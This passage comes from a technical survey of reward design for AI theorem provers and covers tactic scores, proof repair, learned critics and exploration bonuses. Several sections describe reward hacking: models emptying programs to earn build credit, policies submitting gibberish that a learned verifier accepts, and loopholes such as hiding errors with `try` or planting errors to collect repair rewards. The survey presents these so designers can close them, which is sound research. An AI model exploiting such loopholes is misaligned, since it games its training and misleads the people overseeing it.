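| Final reward only | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Final reward and tactic scores | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| No first-error rule | 56.4 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 17.4 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| No baseline | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 17.9 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |
| −0.10 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 ± 0.2 | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.6 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
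| −0.05 before the error, −0.50 from it on | 57.0 ± 0.4 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 17.6 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 0.8 |
| Score on all tokens of the tactic | 56.3 ± 0.6 | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
| Score on the last token | 56.7 ± 0.9 | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.0 | 17.7 ± 0.5 |
| Each tactic also credited with later scores | 55.3 ± 0.4 | 57.5 ± 0.2 | 18.1 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |

The full method scored 1.2 to 1.4 points higher than the final reward alone on three of the four measures and the same on the fourth. For the other prover, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the gains were 0.4 to 1.0 points. On MiniF2F's 244 test problems, 1.3 points is about three problems. The standard deviations appear to come from repeated evaluations of one trained model, so they would not capture variation between training runs. The results are encouraging because the full method never did worse than the final reward alone, but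 they are weak evidence for any single design choice.

The variant that gives −0.10 to every tactic in a failed proof ignores where the error occurred. It did about as well as the full method on MiniF2F and about a point worse on ProofNet, so much of the MiniF2F gain may come from the extra weight on tactic names rather than from Lean's information about which tactics ran. At pass@64, tactic scores without the final reward reached 56.8% on MiniF2F and 17.9% on ProofNet, which was worse than the combination.

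### Rewards for repairing a failed proof

A prover can also read the error message and try again. The message then improves the next attempt directly, so the reward can stay pass-or-fail.

Ji and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter provers to revise their proofs using Lean's error messages. Lean checks each proof as soon as the prover writes it, and any error message is added to the text that the prover reads before revising. The provers first learned the format from about 7,000 examples, many of them failed proofs that the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had corrected. They were then trained by reinforcement learning on statements that the prover had proved in one to four of eight attempts. The reward was based on whether the proof succeeded, with a smaller reward for correct formatting. More elaborate rewards for the structure of a valid proof brought no clear benefit. The loss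 excluded Lean's messages so that the provers did not learn to imitate them.

The table shows pass@32 on MiniF2F, where an attempt includes one revision if the first proof fails.

| Prover | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training with error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 63.1% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 76.6% |

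With one revision, 32 attempts can contain 64 proofs, so part of the gain could come from the extra tries. They don't seem to explain all of the Kimina-based prover's gain, since its original version reached only 67.2% with 128 separate proofs. The DeepSeek-based prover beat its own original version, given 128 proofs, by 0.4 points, or one problem. The Kimina-based prover's benefit came from revision itself, since its first proofs alone reached 64.7%, slightly less than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training collapsed when Ji and colleagues averaged the loss within each response, as Kim and Yun do, because each token in a long response then had too little influence. Weighting all tokens equally prevented the collapse.

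*Goedel-Prover-V2* feeds Lean's errors back to the prover, which raised the number of PutnamBench problems it solved from 44 to 57. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) reports that self-correction raised the 32-billion-parameter model's pass@32 on MiniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4%. But a corrected attempt involves more than one proof.

*OProver* (2026) gives each round of revision its own reward. A round earns 0.8 if Lean accepts the proof, plus 0.2 if the format is also correct, and zero otherwise. The software pools all rounds of all attempts at a theorem into one group before it calculates advantages. Suppose four attempts have two rounds each, and the only one of the eight proofs that passes comes from a second round. That round gets an advantage of +2.65. Each of the others gets −0.38, including the failed first round that led to the repair, so the policy learns to repair failed proofs without learning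 to produce them.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) presents a graded version. Tan trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks programs against formal specifications. The model had up to four attempts at each task and saw its last failed program and the error message before each retry. GRPO compared the total reward for each sequence of attempts.

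| Result of an attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Verifies on attempt 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1, 0.75, 0.56 or 0.42 |
| Builds but fails verification | 0.1 |
| Does not build | 0 |
| Has an unreadable format | −0.1 |
| Changes the specification or bypasses verification | −0.5 |

The share of held-out tasks that the model solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%, but hardly any of this gain came from repair. In 800 logged training sequences, the model succeeded on the first attempt 242 times. It repaired only 14 of the 558 failed first attempts, and in 293 of the 558 its later edits shrank to nothing or almost nothing. Tan concludes that the model became better at first attempts before it could repair reliably. A score that counts success on any of four attempts does not distinguish between these two abilities.

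### Repair against a fresh attempt

A reward for repair makes sense only if repairing a failed proof works better than starting again. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested this on hard MiniF2F problems with two models, without further training. They kept one failed proof constant for each problem and gave each model four tries under each condition.

| What the model saw | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
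|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Also its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Also its failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |

In both repair conditions, the model also saw a notice that its earlier attempt had failed. Seeing the failed proof made both models perform worse, apparently because they copied it. When they saw the proof without the error message, DeepSeek-Prover reproduced it exactly in 61% of tries and Qwen in 17%. Adding the error message reversed most of the decline for Qwen, mainly where the failed proof used outdated Lean 3 syntax. Over 64 successive attempts at 11 problems, DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 25% of runs with repair and 75% with fresh starts. Qwen succeeded in 45% and 63%, though with so few problems the difference could be chance.

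*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a similar case, a 1966 Putnam problem on which repeated self-correction kept a flawed chain of lemmas while independent restarts with the same compute found a valid proof. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that training can teach a prover to use error messages better than these frozen models did. But evaluations of repair should always compare it with fresh attempts that use the same compute.

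Repair looks better for single tactics. In Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, a small stepwise prover passed each rejected tactic to a second model, along with the proof state and the error message. With eight tactics per state and one repair for each rejected tactic, the share of theorems proved rose from 34.8% to 38.7%. Repair still helped when both versions had the same time per theorem. The repair model was much larger than the prover, however, and the experiment did not test how well it would have done at proposing fresh tactics. The chance of a successful repair depended strongly on the kind of error:

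| Kind of error | Rejected tactics | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification made no progress | 10,110 | 14.6% |
| `apply` or `exact` failed | 1,600 | 13.2% |
| Unknown name | 7,164 | 5.4% |
| Rewriting failed | 16,141 | 4.7% |
| Type mismatch | 17,839 | 1.8% |
| All kinds | 89,634 | 6.2% |

"Repaired" here means only that Lean accepted the new tactic, which is the same weak signal as before. The run produced 5,543 such repairs but only 83 newly proved theorems, and it failed to prove six theorems that the prover had solved without repair. Rewarding each accepted repair would have meant giving about 67 rewards for every newly proved theorem.

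Supervised training on known corrections avoids rewards, but it depends on realistic errors. Wang and colleagues made 260,125 broken proofs from 39,492 valid ones and trained models to repair them. For the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2, the share of proofs repaired in one try rose from 15.5% to 34.6%. The gain came almost entirely from proofs broken by automatically swapping a tactic or a library theorem. On proofs where a language model had rewritten a line incorrectly, which are probably closer to a prover's own mistakes, the share fell from 20.0% to 18.5%.

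### Earning the reward without better proofs

The clearest observed problem is that programs earn credit just for building. During Tan's training, the share of validation attempts that built rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that verified rose only from 1–2% to about 10%. In one logged sequence, the model wrote a serious attempt with a loop, then replaced it with an empty body, which built and qualified for the same 0.1 reward. Four programs that only build earn 0.4 in total, almost as much as a program that verifies on the fourth attempt after three that did not build. An earlier run with graded rewards also drifted towards templates designed to build.

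Harmless tactics also appear in real proofs, though no experiment shows that tactic scores made them more common. Kim and Yun describe their trained model's failed proof of a 2019 Olympiad problem about an unknown function. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that cannot handle the problem. Only the call to `omega` counted as an error. One proof by the untrained STP-Lean similarly ends with nine copies of `<;> assumption`, which do nothing when no goals remain.

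Lean has a check for tactics that leave the proof state unchanged, and *ProofOptimizer* (2025) uses it to remove such tactics from finished proofs. A reward could use the same check to ignore them. The check would not catch the nine substitutions, because each adds a new hypothesis to the proof state.

Other routes follow from the scoring rules, but the experiments above do not report them. The simplest is to hide errors:

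```lean
  try nlinarith
  try omega
  try simp
```

In Lean, `try` runs a tactic and, if it fails, continues without an error. A policy could wrap every doubtful step this way and get −0.05 for each instead of −0.10. It could also leave goals open and stop before anything fails. Under Kim and Yun's rules, an attempt that exceeds the time limit gets a tactic score of zero, higher than any other failure, which gives very slow proofs a small advantage. A designer can close these loopholes by scoring the tactic inside `try` and giving timeouts and open goals the lower score.

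Moving the error later is harder to prevent. In a proof with ten tactics, of which only one fails, the scores add up to −0.95 if the failing tactic comes second, but −0.55 if the policy does the nine easy steps first, although the proof contains the same work. Sometimes the easy steps should come first, so a rule against this order would also penalize good proofs.

A policy that can already prove a theorem could also plant an easy error to earn a reward for fixing it. If a valid proof earns 1 and a successful repair adds 0.2, misspelling a tactic's name and then correcting it earns 1.2, compared with 1 for writing the correct proof at once. *OProver*'s rule removes this incentive by giving the planted error a negative advantage. In Tan's scheme, one deliberate failure that still builds, followed by success, earns 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.85, less than the 1 for immediate success. With a weaker discount,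 where each further attempt multiplied the reward for success by 0.95 instead of 0.75, the same sequence would earn 1.05, more than immediate success.

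## Using a learned critic to score progress

Lean's log does not show whether the goals a tactic leaves open are provable. A critic, a learned model that estimates how promising an unfinished proof is, could in principle give a low score to dead ends such as the one after `use a, b` in `product_form`. Its scores may be wrong, and how much that matters depends on whether they only direct a search or also serve as the policy's reward.

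### What critics predict and how they learn it

Many critics predict the chance that the prover will prove a goal. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, trained one that takes a goal and splits probability between two words, PROVABLE and UNPROVABLE. In the training labels, which come from finished searches, a goal that the search proved gets 1, and a goal on which every sampled tactic failed gets 0. A goal that the search visited often but never settled gets the search's own estimate of its chance of being proved. A better policy might have found the right tactic for a goal labeled 0, so the scores go out of date as the prover improves.

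Other critics predict the number of steps left, as AlphaProof's does. For *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran searches with ReProver, kept the shortest proof of each theorem and labelled every state with the number of steps left. Most of these proofs had only one or two steps, so the team sampled long proofs far more heavily, which raised the average length from 2.5 steps to 10.1. The trained critic predicts the exact number 75.8% of the time when given the earlier tactics as well as the current state, and 62.5% when given only the current state. With the earlier tactics, its mean error is 3.15 steps, so its wrong predictions are off by about 13 steps on average.

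All of these labels come from completed proofs, so the training data contains no dead ends. A critic trained on them would still predict some number of remaining steps for the state after `use a, b`, even though no number of steps can finish the proof from there.

A critic can also learn from comparisons. *Compile to Compress* (2026) trains one on pairs of nodes from search trees, where one node in each pair is preferred to the other. The critic's scores determine how often the next search expands each node, and that search supplies new pairs for the next round of training.

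### A theorem with two subgoals

When a tactic splits a goal, the prover has to prove every part, so the search needs a rule for combining the critic's scores. Lample and colleagues multiply them. Suppose tactic A turns a theorem into two subgoals that score 0.9 and 0.5, and tactic B turns it into a single goal that scores 0.4. A is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the search prefers it. (The real search also takes into account the policy's own preferences and how often it has tried each tactic.)

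The next pass through A works on both subgoals. Suppose it proves the first and turns the second into a goal that scores 0.2. The pass then has a value of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, which lowers A's average to 0.325, and the search switches to B. If the search ended there, the training label would be 1 for the first subgoal and 0.2 for the second, provided the search had visited the second often enough to keep it.

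Multiplying subgoal scores assumes that the subgoals are independent, as Lample and colleagues acknowledge. In `product_form`, a prover could put off choosing x and y and treat `x > 0`, `y > 0` and the equation as three goals with two blanks to fill in. Each goal is easy alone, but solving one can make another false. For example, x = 0 and y = ab − 1 satisfy the equation but violate `x > 0`. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps goals with unfilled blanks together in one state and splits them only when no blanks remain.

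The critic in *REAP* predicts how many tactics remain, and the search scores a set of subgoals only by the hardest one. *NanoProof* (2026) similarly predicts the depth of the remaining proof. *QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, 2025), a system for Rocq, instead adds up the steps across subgoals. It gives a goal that needs n steps the value γⁿ, so multiplying values adds the step counts. With γ = 0.9, a subgoal that needs one step has the value 0.9 and a subgoal that needs five has the value 0.59. Their product is 0.53, or 0.9⁶, which corresponds to six steps.

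These rules can rank the same two tactics differently. If tactic A leaves two subgoals that need three and four steps, and tactic B leaves one goal that needs five, QEDCartographer ranks B higher because it counts seven steps for A, while *REAP* ranks A higher because it counts only four.

### The case against hand-made rewards

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues designed their critic as an alternative to rewarding visible signs of progress, because they argue that a policy will learn to produce those signs without advancing the proof. If simpler goals earn a reward, the policy may learn to call `exfalso`, which replaces any goal with `False`, a very simple goal that is provable only if the hypotheses contradict each other. If errors are penalized, the policy may keep calling `simpl`, which cannot fail but may change nothing. The researchers make the same criticism of TacticZero's hand-tuned rewards.

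Their critic learns to satisfy an equation that contains no explicit reward:

$$V(s) = \max_a\Big(\gamma\prod_{s'} V(s')\Big)$$

Here s is a goal, a is a tactic, and the product runs over the subgoals s′ that the tactic leaves. A tactic that closes the goal leaves no subgoals, so the product is empty and equals 1, and a goal that one tactic can close has the value γ. As in ProD-RL, no value exceeds 1, so adding trivial subgoals cannot raise a score.

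This protection holds for the exact solution of the equation, which a trained critic only approximates. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues therefore use known outcomes to train the critic. They first train it on the lengths of human-written proofs. During reinforcement learning, they also store the length of the shortest known proof of each goal and update it when the system finds a shorter one. They assign a target of zero to goals on which every proposed tactic fails.

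With a limit of 512 search steps per theorem, a system that ranks proof states with a learned critic proved 2,445 theorems in a large collection of Rocq projects. Proverbot9001, an earlier system with the same kind of tactic predictor, proved 2,259. The two systems also search differently, so the critic may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner comparison, on a verified C compiler, used the same search with both ranking methods. It proved 22% more theorems when it ranked states by the critic than when it used the tactic predictor's probabilities.

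### How much critics improve a search

George and colleagues mixed their predicted step count with the policy's own probabilities and varied the weight between them:

| Weight on the predicted steps | Mathlib theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 | 18.5% |

The critic is useful as a supplement but does badly alone, perhaps because its training data contained no dead ends. George and colleagues suggest using its predictions as a reward for reinforcement learning but did not try it. The last row of the table is a reason for caution, since a policy trained on the predictions alone would rely on the signal that performed worst.

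The choice of training labels also matters. Lample and colleagues compared their critic with one trained on "hard" labels, meaning 0 for every goal the search had not proved, and with a search that gave every open goal the same score. They used Metamath and Equations, a simple environment they built for proving identities and inequalities.

| Critic | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
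|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% |
| Hard labels | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| Search estimates for unsettled goals | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% |

Each figure comes from a single training run. Hard labels worked nearly as well as estimates on Metamath, where Polu and Sutskever had used them earlier, but on Equations they were slightly worse than no critic. Some proofs in Equations take over 100 steps, so a search often leaves a promising goal unproved. Labeling these goals zero trains the critic to give them low scores.

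*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) prompts an existing prover to act as the critic, without training it for the task. The search builds a tree of proof plans in ordinary language. The critic scores each proposed next step from 0 to 100 five times, and the search averages the scores. A prover then writes complete Lean proofs that follow the plan. A step's value is the critic's average score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, plus the share of these proofs that Lean accepts. The table shows success rates on MiniF2F.

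| Method | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 32 attempts | 64 attempts | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent whole proofs | 75.2% | 76.3% | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| Search with the critic's score only | 73.7% | 74.2% | 81.6% | 82.5% |
| Search with both parts | 77.1% | 79.3% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

With the critic's score alone, the search did worse than no search. The version that also used Lean's verdicts did two to five points better than the critic-only version, which is hard to explain from the method as Bodla and Yang describe it. Each attempt is a proof of the whole theorem, so Lean's part of the value stays at zero until an attempt succeeds, and by then the theorem counts as solved. Until that point, both versions depend on the critic alone and should do equally well. False successes don't explain the gap, since an audit of the axioms behind each proof found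 none on this test set. The ablation also had no run with Lean's verdicts alone, so it leaves the critic's contribution unclear.

A more informative test varied the critic while Goedel-Prover-V2-8B generated both the plans and the proofs. The success rate was 84.2% when Goedel-Prover-V2-8B was also the critic, 82.7% with Kimina-Prover and 86.1% with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The choice of critic evidently changes the search's success rate by a few points.

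### Guiding a search and paying a reward

In all of these experiments, the critic guided the search and the proof assistant checked the proofs. A bad critic could therefore waste compute and leave theorems unproved within the budget, but it could not make an invalid proof count. Strong systems use critics in this role, including *Aristotle* (2025), which solves problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The risk is somewhat greater when the critic can also discard states, because a mistake can lose a proof that more search would have found. *VERITAS* (2026), for example, drops any partial proof that its critic rates as infeasible.

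A critic that only guides the search still affects training indirectly, because the policy learns from the proofs that the search finds. In *REAP*, where every tactic carries a penalty of one unit, training led to proofs with fewer steps but more work in each tactic. Wang and colleagues regard this partly as better-organized reasoning, but a penalty that ignores the size of a tactic would also be expected to produce it. Either way, the policy trains only on valid proofs.

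Using the critic's score as the reward removes this protection. The policy can then earn reward without a valid proof, and training favors whatever the critic overrates. Under GRPO, even tiny scoring errors can have a large effect, just as tiny lemma bonuses do. If four attempts all fail and the critic scores three of them at 0.30 and one at 0.34, GRPO reinforces the last as strongly as it would the only valid proof in a group, although the difference may be pure noise.

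Lample and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to using a learned critic to score progress. In one version of their training, the policy imitated the tactics that the search had favoured, whether or not they led to a proof. The critic partly determined which tactics the search favoured. The other versions trained only on valid proofs.

| What the policy learned from | Metamath validation | Equations |
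|---|---|---|
| Tactics the search favoured, proved or not | 51.6% | 37.5% |
| All valid proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 37.5% |
| Only the smallest valid proofs of the theorem | 68.6% | 71.3% |

Learning from unproved preferences was worse on Metamath and no better on Equations. But choosing small proofs made a much bigger difference than excluding unproved tactics, so the experiment gives only limited support for keeping the critic out of the policy's training.

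### How well models judge Lean proofs

FormalRewardBench, published by Ulusan and colleagues in May 2026, tests models that might serve as a source of reward. It contains 250 pairs, each with a valid and an invalid proof of a MiniF2F problem. The invalid proofs come in five types, with 50 pairs of each:

- a valid proof with one small change, such as a swapped hypothesis;
- a failed proof with comments that defend its reasoning;
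- Python code in place of a Lean proof;
- a proof with a typical model error, such as the wrong lemma;
- a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails.

In the pointwise test, the model scores each proof separately, and the valid one must score higher. In the pairwise test, the model is given both proofs twice, once in each order, and must choose the valid one both times. Guessing independently each time would succeed in 25% of pairs.

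| Model | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Selene-1-70B, trained as a judge | 46.8% | 44.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 36.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 13.7% | 9.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The specialized provers did far worse than the best general model, probably because their training rewards them for writing valid proofs and never for spotting errors. Some also strongly favored whichever proof came first. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose correctly 94.9% of the time when the valid proof was first and 9.8% when it was second. Yet this model was the best critic in Bodla and Yang's search, so skill at judging finished Lean proofs may be a poor predictor of skill at rating the next step of a plan.

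The pairwise results also varied widely by type of error:

| Type of invalid proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small change | 46% | 44% | 28% |
| Misleading comments | 52% | 44% | 34% |
| Python code | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Typical model error | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| Long and sophisticated | 60% | 20% | 2% |

The two models trained as judges almost always rejected Python code, but this only requires recognizing the language. They were most often wrong about typical errors and long proofs. A policy rewarded by CompassJudger could therefore learn to write long, impressive-looking proofs that fail. Claude did worst on small changes. It also had an unusual advantage, because the same model had written the invalid proofs or the misleading comments in them.

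The strongest models in the test date from late 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But a higher score would not show whether a model can safely supply rewards. Every pair contains a valid proof, which Lean could identify with certainty. A critic is needed when both proofs fail but one is closer to success, and the benchmark has no such pairs. Ulusan and colleagues leave open whether a better score on it leads to better training.

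### A hacked verifier in informal mathematics

The clearest evidence about using a learned judge to supply the reward comes from informal mathematics, where models write ordinary text and no proof assistant checks it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems with known answers. A program first compared each response with the known answer. If the program rejected the response, a language model called the verifier checked it again, so that correct answers in an unusual format could still be accepted.

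An off-the-shelf verifier with 1.5 billion parameters improved the trained model's average score on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned this verifier to judge answers. On a fixed test set, the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and its approvals became more reliable. But when they used the fine-tuned verifier in reinforcement learning, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell. The model had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The best checkpoint reached 55.6%, and training later collapsed.

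In a separate test, the off-the-shelf verifier accepted empty symbols as correct answers 23.6% of the time, but the policy never found this weakness during training. A training run without visible gaming is therefore weak evidence that a reward is robust.

A verifier that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning was much more reliable. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives the policy more to manipulate. Lample and colleagues' critic also gives its verdict without written reasoning, which may make it harder to exploit. But its task is harder, because it judges unfinished proofs without the known answers that Huang and colleagues' verifiers could compare responses with.

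### Limiting the damage

The simplest defence is to use the critic only in the search and train the policy only on proofs that the kernel accepts. This gives up partial credit on theorems where every attempt fails, although a better search may turn some of those failures into proofs.

Frequent retraining helps in either role if the data includes failures. When the critic overrates a dead end, the search follows it and fails, and the next version of the critic learns a lower score. Lample and colleagues updated their models every five minutes, which worked better on Equations than updating every hour or every six hours. They updated both the policy and the critic, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the critic. *REAP* retrains its critic only on successful proofs, so the data never includes the dead ends that the critic overrated.

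If the score must enter the reward, the designer can pay only for changes in it. This is potential-based shaping. Without discounting, a step from state s to state s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the critic's score. Over a whole attempt the intermediate scores cancel, leaving

$$\sum_t \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

Suppose a policy moves back and forth between states that score 0.3 and 0.8. If each visit earned the state's score, the reward would grow without limit. If the reward is instead the change in score, each return to 0.3 cancels the 0.5 earned by moving to 0.8. The designer must also set Φ to zero at the end of every attempt, successful or not. Otherwise, a policy that starts at 0.3 could stop in a state that the critic wrongly scores at 0.9 and keep the difference of 0.6.

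With that rule, the critic adds the same total, −Φ(s_start), to every attempt at the same theorem, so it cannot change which attempts rank highest. Adding this total to the reward of a whole attempt therefore has no effect under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. Shaping helps only if the training method credits individual steps.

Kim and Yun interpret their tactic scores similarly. The ideal score would be the chance of completing a valid proof from the current point, which rises with each correct step and drops to zero at the first error. They present this as an explanation and claim no guarantee. Their method rewards tactics with fixed amounts rather than differences between scores, so the cancellation above does not apply.

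## Paying for new proof states during search

Without a critic, a search that has not yet found a proof has no reward to guide it. An exploration bonus supplies one by rewarding the search for each new proof state it reaches. This works well in a maze, because the exit must be somewhere new and the number of places is limited. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that mathematics is less suited to this method, because only some new states are interesting. A prover can also produce new states without limit.

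### How RMaxTS works

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adapts RMax, an older exploration algorithm, to proof search. Its method, RMaxTS, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly selects a node, expands it and updates the records along the path to it. In RMaxTS, each node is a proof state. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Starting from the theorem, the search decides at each node whether to move to one of its children or to expand the node itself.
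2. The prover receives the tactics that led to the selected node, with the current proof state as a comment, and writes the rest of the proof. If Lean accepts it, the search ends.
3. Otherwise, the software cuts the new text at the first error and splits the valid part into tactics. It follows these tactics down the tree from the selected node. If a tactic leads to the same state as an existing child, the search moves to that child. If not, it adds a new node.
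4. The iteration earns 1 if it added at least one node and 0 if it added none. The search records this bonus for every choice on the path.

(The paper's pseudocode has the test in step 4 the wrong way round, so an implementer should follow the equation in the text.)

The selection in step 1 takes the choice a at node s with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{W(s,a)}{N(s,a)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\sum_{a'}N(s,a')}{N(s,a)}},\qquad W=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,n-t}R_t,\quad N=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,n-t}$$

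Here n is the number of times the search has made that choice, and R_t is the bonus received the t-th time. The first term is an average of past bonuses, and the second favours choices the search has rarely tried.

The discount γ, set to 0.99, gives recent bonuses more weight. New states become harder to find as the tree grows, so old bonuses are a poor guide to future ones. If a choice earned a bonus on each of its first 100 tries and on none of the next 100, its ordinary average is 0.5 but its discounted average is 0.27.

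### Five iterations on a small tree

The theorem `product_form` is an invented example. State A follows the dead end `use a, b`, and state B follows the correct `use a - 1, b - 1`. The search tries any untried choice first, as is usual for scores of this kind.

| Iteration | Scores at the root | Node expanded | Tactics Lean accepts | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only one choice | root | `use a, b`, `constructor` | 1 |
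| 2 | A is untried | A | `constructor` | 0 |
| 3 | expand root 2.18, A 1.18 | root | `use a - 1, b - 1`, `constructor` | 1 |
| 4 | B is untried | B | `constructor`, `linarith` | 1 |
| 5 | expand root 2.18, A 1.66, B 2.66 | the state after B's `constructor` | the rest of the proof | search ends |

In iteration 2, the prover repeats a tactic already in the tree, so the visit to A earns no bonus. In iteration 4, `constructor` leads to an existing node, but `linarith` adds a new one, which is enough to earn the bonus.

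The search left A only because the prover happened to repeat itself there. A cannot lead to a proof, but any tactic that reached a new state below it would have earned the same bonus as progress below B.

### Small gains, and only at large budgets

With a budget of 3,200 attempts per problem, RMaxTS proved 55.0% of MiniF2F's test problems and 21.5% of ProofNet's. The same model without any search proved 54.9% and 22.0%, so the search made no real difference at that budget. Xin and colleagues found gains on MiniF2F at larger budgets:

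| Method | 25,600 attempts | 102,400 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent whole proofs | 58.4% ± 0.5 | 60.2% |
| Tree search without the bonus | 58.2% ± 0.3 | 61.1% |
| Bonus without discounting | 58.6% ± 0.3 | 60.7% |
| Bonus with discounting, but the prover does not see the proof state | 58.4% ± 0.3 | 61.1% |
| Full RMaxTS | 59.6% ± 0.6 | 62.7% |

The bonus helped only in combination with discounting. At the largest budget, tree search solved four more of the 244 problems with the bonus than without it, and each figure at that budget comes from a single run. RMaxTS has the advantage of needing fewer generated tokens per attempt (245 on average, against 496 for whole proofs), because the prover continues an existing partial proof.

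These results date from 2024, and later systems score much higher. The 4-billion-parameter *Pythagoras-Prover* proves 86.1% of MiniF2F with 32 whole-proof attempts. *REAP*, the stepwise system from Wang and colleagues, reaches 79.9% on MiniF2F and 33.9% on ProofNet with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 32 searches per problem. Better policies probably explain most of the improvement, but the search methods have changed too. Like AlphaProof, *REAP* and *NanoProof* use a critic to guide the search. *IneqAgent* (2026), which proves inequalities, combines a language model's score with a heuristic score based partly on Lean's checks.

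*REAP* removes repeated states but gives no reward for new ones. If a tactic returns to a state already on the current path, the search discards it. If two tactics lead from a node to the same state, the search merges them and adds their probabilities.

### When two states count as the same

RMaxTS compares a new state only with the children of one node, so the search can receive the bonus twice for a state it reaches by two routes. It also does not compare a state with its parent, so the pseudocode would add a new node for `skip`, a tactic that does nothing.

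Comparing each state with the whole tree would solve this problem, but the designer must still decide which differences matter. Consider this proof:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (hx : x ≥ 2) : x ^ 2 ≥ 4 := by
  have h1 : x - 2 ≥ 0 := by linarith
  have h2 : x + 2 ≥ 0 := by linarith
  have h3 : (1 : ℝ) + 1 = 2 := by norm_num
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg h1 h2]
```

The facts `h1` and `h2` are useful because their product gives the result. The fact `h3` is irrelevant, and a prover could keep adding irrelevant facts such as 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4, reaching a new state each time. The table shows how four ways of comparing states treat changes to this proof.

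| Change | Compare the printed text | Rename hypotheses by position | Also ignore their order | Compare only the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give `h1` another name | new | same | same | same |
| Swap `h1` and `h2` | new | new | same | same |
| Add `h3` | new | new | new | same |
| Add `h1` and `h2` | new | new | new | same |

Ideally, only the last row would count as new, and none of the four methods achieves this.

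Renaming is still worthwhile. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LEAN-GitHub*, found that over half of the intermediate states in long searches were duplicates, often differing only in the names of hypotheses. They modified Lean to rename hypotheses by the order in which it stores them. *LeanTutor* (2026) also renames variables by position when it compares proof states. Xu (2026), in *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted*, ignores names too, and merges matching states wherever they occur in the search. Xu's prover solves 50.0% of MiniF2F's test problems without a language model, though no experiment isolates the effect of merging.

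These three methods keep the order of the hypotheses. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (2026) allows for reordering in theorem statements. It found 1,747 redundant proofs among 286,264 statements in Lean's main libraries. A similar method should work for proof states, as long as each variable comes before the hypotheses that use it.

Irrelevant facts are harder to deal with, because whether a fact is useful depends on a proof that the search has not yet found. Comparing only the goal would stop the prover from earning bonuses for `h3`, but `have` never changes the main goal, so the search would also ignore `h1` and `h2`. Testing for logical equivalence has the same drawback. Adding a fact that follows from the hypotheses never changes what can be proved from them, so a strict test would never count such a fact as new.

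### Learned similarity

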